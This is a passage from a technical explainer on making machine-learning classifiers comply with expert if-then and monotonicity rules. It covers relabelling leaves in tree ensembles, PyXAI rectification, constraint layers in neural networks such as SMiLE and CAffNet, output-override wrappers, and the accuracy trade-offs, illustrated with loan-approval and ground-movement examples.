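The constraint is stronger than an extra training record because training has to satisfy it exactly, and because it covers every pair of pages to which the same two logical rules apply. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier for Twitter spam accounts to satisfy five requirements. It detected 5.4% fewer spam accounts than an unconstrained XGBoost classifier, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher.

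Repeatedly training and verifying a network may not end. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason not to rely on the method, along with the computation needed to retrain a large network each time.

### Relabelling leaves

An engineer can change the leaves that cause a violation in a tree ensemble without retraining it. Kumar's two-tree example breaks the groundwater rule within a kilometre of a free face, where the second tree adds 0.2 to the first tree's leaf value of −0.1 or 0.05.

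Lowering both leaves of the first tree to −0.2 brings the totals down to 0, so the rule holds. But these leaves cover all groundwater deeper than 2.5 metres, so the classifier also stops predicting movement at a site near a riverbank with groundwater at 3 metres, where the rule does not apply. To avoid this, the engineer splits the two leaves at 5 metres and changes only the deeper part of each.

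In *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis developed a general theory of rectification, which changes a classifier as little as possible to make it comply with expert knowledge. For classifiers with two classes, *Rectifying Mono-Label Boolean Classifiers* (2022) shows that only one operation meets their conditions for rectification. With a single if-then rule, the rectified classifier returns the class the rule requires for inputs that satisfy the rule's premise, and its original class for all other inputs.

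PyXAI, a Python library for explaining classifiers, can rectify a decision tree or a random forest with two classes. According to PyXAI's *Rectification for Random Forests*, the program rectifies a forest by rectifying each tree. For Rule B, which requires approval if Income is at least 1, the three toy trees change as follows:

| Tree | Votes to approve before | Votes to approve after |
|---|---|---|
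| Income | Income at least 2 | Income at least 1 |
| PaymentHistory | PaymentHistory at least 1 | PaymentHistory at least 1, or Income at least 1 |
| Debt | Debt 0 | Debt 0, or Income at least 1 |

Every tree now approves all 27 applicants in the premise region, including the 11 whom the classifier used to reject. No tree's vote changes for applicants with Income 0, so their classes stay the same. Changing any two of the trees would have been enough for a majority.

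PyXAI's *Rectification for Boosted Trees* lists boosted trees as not yet supported. An engineer can get the same effect by adding a tree to the ensemble. In Kumar's example, the new tree would give −0.25 where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres and 0 elsewhere. The highest existing total under the rule's premise is 0.25, so no total there would stay positive. For a larger ensemble, a safe amount to subtract is the sum of each tree's highest leaf in the premise region, plus a small margin for rounding.

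Marquis notes in *Rectifying Classifiers* that rectification assumes the expert is more reliable than the classifier. If the rule is wrong, the repair turns correct predictions into errors. The engineer should therefore show the expert some counterexamples before making the change, especially any that match real records.

### Building the rule into a neural network

An engineer can repair a neural network, which has no decision-tree leaves to relabel, by limiting its scores with a simpler function. Suppose a loan network approves when its score is above 0, Income runs from 0 to 1, and a rule requires approval when Income is at least 0.5. If the program raises any score below Income − 0.4 to that value, the score is at least 0.1 whenever Income is at least 0.5, so the network approves as the rule requires. The proof involves only the simpler function, so it holds for a network of any size.

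*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) uses this idea with simple upper and lower limits that the program learns along with the network. During training, a solver looks for counterexamples that the limits would allow, and training adjusts the limits to remove them. A final phase repeats this until the solver proves that none remain or the program runs out of steps, in which case it can still report an upper bound on the worst violation. The limits may allow outputs that the network would never produce, so the method sometimes corrects violations that could not have occurred.

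Their paper deals with requirements that compare two inputs, such as monotonicity. It names two earlier methods, including the original version of SMiLE, that guarantee requirements on single inputs, such as if-then rules. Every network in the 2025 experiments had no violations, but some accuracy was lost. On images of handwritten digits, an unconstrained network recognised zeros with 99.6% accuracy. Networks that had to keep their scores stable under small changes to any image reached between 98.8% and 95.9%, and accuracy fell as the permitted changes grew.

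In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a layer to the network that forces its outputs to satisfy linear constraints, which may depend on the input. They train this layer together with the rest of the network because correcting outputs only after training may give worse results. They note that penalizing violations during training does not guarantee that the outputs will satisfy the constraints.

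### Overriding the output

The simplest guaranteed repair is to wrap the classifier in a program that returns the required class when an input meets the rule's premise and the classifier's answer otherwise. This works for any classifier, including one too large to verify. It changes the answer only for counterexamples, while the input filters that Sato and colleagues build from violation ranges also block some inputs on which the classifier follows the rule.

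Some rules allow several classes. For example, one rule for the aircraft system ACAS Xu forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, so the wrapper still has to choose among the other four pieces of advice. Leino and colleagues solve this with an extra layer that reorders the network's ranking of the classes to satisfy the rules. They prove that the layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules permit it. If the rules contradict each other for an input, the layer returns no class. In their tests on three benchmarks, the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per run, and this time does not depend on the size of the network.

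A wrapper can break a requirement that the classifier used to meet. Suppose the bank adds one that approves everyone with an Income of exactly 1, to support that group. The toy classifier still rejects an applicant with Income 2, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 2, so a rise in Income from 1 to 2 can now turn an approval into a rejection. Rule B does not cause this problem. Its premise has no upper limit on Income, so applicants who meet it still do if their income rises.

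A wrapper also does not change the classifier's behaviour outside the premise region. If the groundwater at the site with a 91% probability of movement were at 4.99 metres instead of 5.65, the wrapper would have no effect, and the classifier might still predict movement with high confidence. Such a jump at the boundary suggests the classifier gives groundwater too little weight in general, which only retraining can correct.

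### The cost in accuracy

Kumar trained 33 variants of his classifiers, and none both exceeded 80% accuracy and met all the requirements. The unconstrained variants had accuracies from 74.0% to 84.2%, and those with monotone constraints from 67.2% to 70.5%. For this comparison, he measured only the shaking requirement, on 120 sampled profiles. The results therefore show how much monotonicity reduces accuracy on these data, but not how much the if-then rules do.

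Overriding the classifier when it breaks an if-then rule may reduce accuracy very little. An override can lower test accuracy by at most the share of test records that meet the rule's premise. All four training observations that meet the premise of Kumar's distance rule agree with it, so overriding the classifier on them would cause no errors.

Overrides for all three if-then rules would also preserve the shaking requirement if they set the score to a fixed, very low value. Stronger shaking can move a site out of the region where the distance rule applies, but that can only raise its score. Adding these overrides to the monotone XGBoost classifier would therefore make it meet all four requirements, which none of the five classifiers in the table does. Any change from its 69.3% accuracy would come almost entirely from sites with groundwater deeper than 5 metres, and Kumar does not report how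 many there are. He mentions overriding outputs as a possible extension of his work.

Enforcing monotonicity does not always reduce accuracy. Alif and Afrin compared five methods with unconstrained training on six tasks, and the AUCs differed by at most 0.01 in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Kumar's loss of 13 percentage points for XGBoost may be due more to his data. The unconstrained classifiers learned that, over part of the range, movement becomes less likely as shaking increases, a pattern that could be peculiar to Christchurch. Since the test sites come from the same earthquake, a classifier that learns such a pattern scores better on them, but it may not do better in the next earthquake. Data from a second earthquake would help settle this.

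A classifier can also follow every rule and still be poor. One that always predicts "no movement" would meet more requirements than any of the five in Kumar's table, because his three if-then rules all require that class and a constant score satisfies the requirement that the score never fall as shaking increases. Likewise, a network that approved every applicant would follow all eleven rules in the loan study. Experts can exclude such classifiers by adding at least one rule for the opposite class. For example, a rule could require the classifier to predict movement where groundwater is shallow, a riverbank is a few metres away and the shaking is strong.
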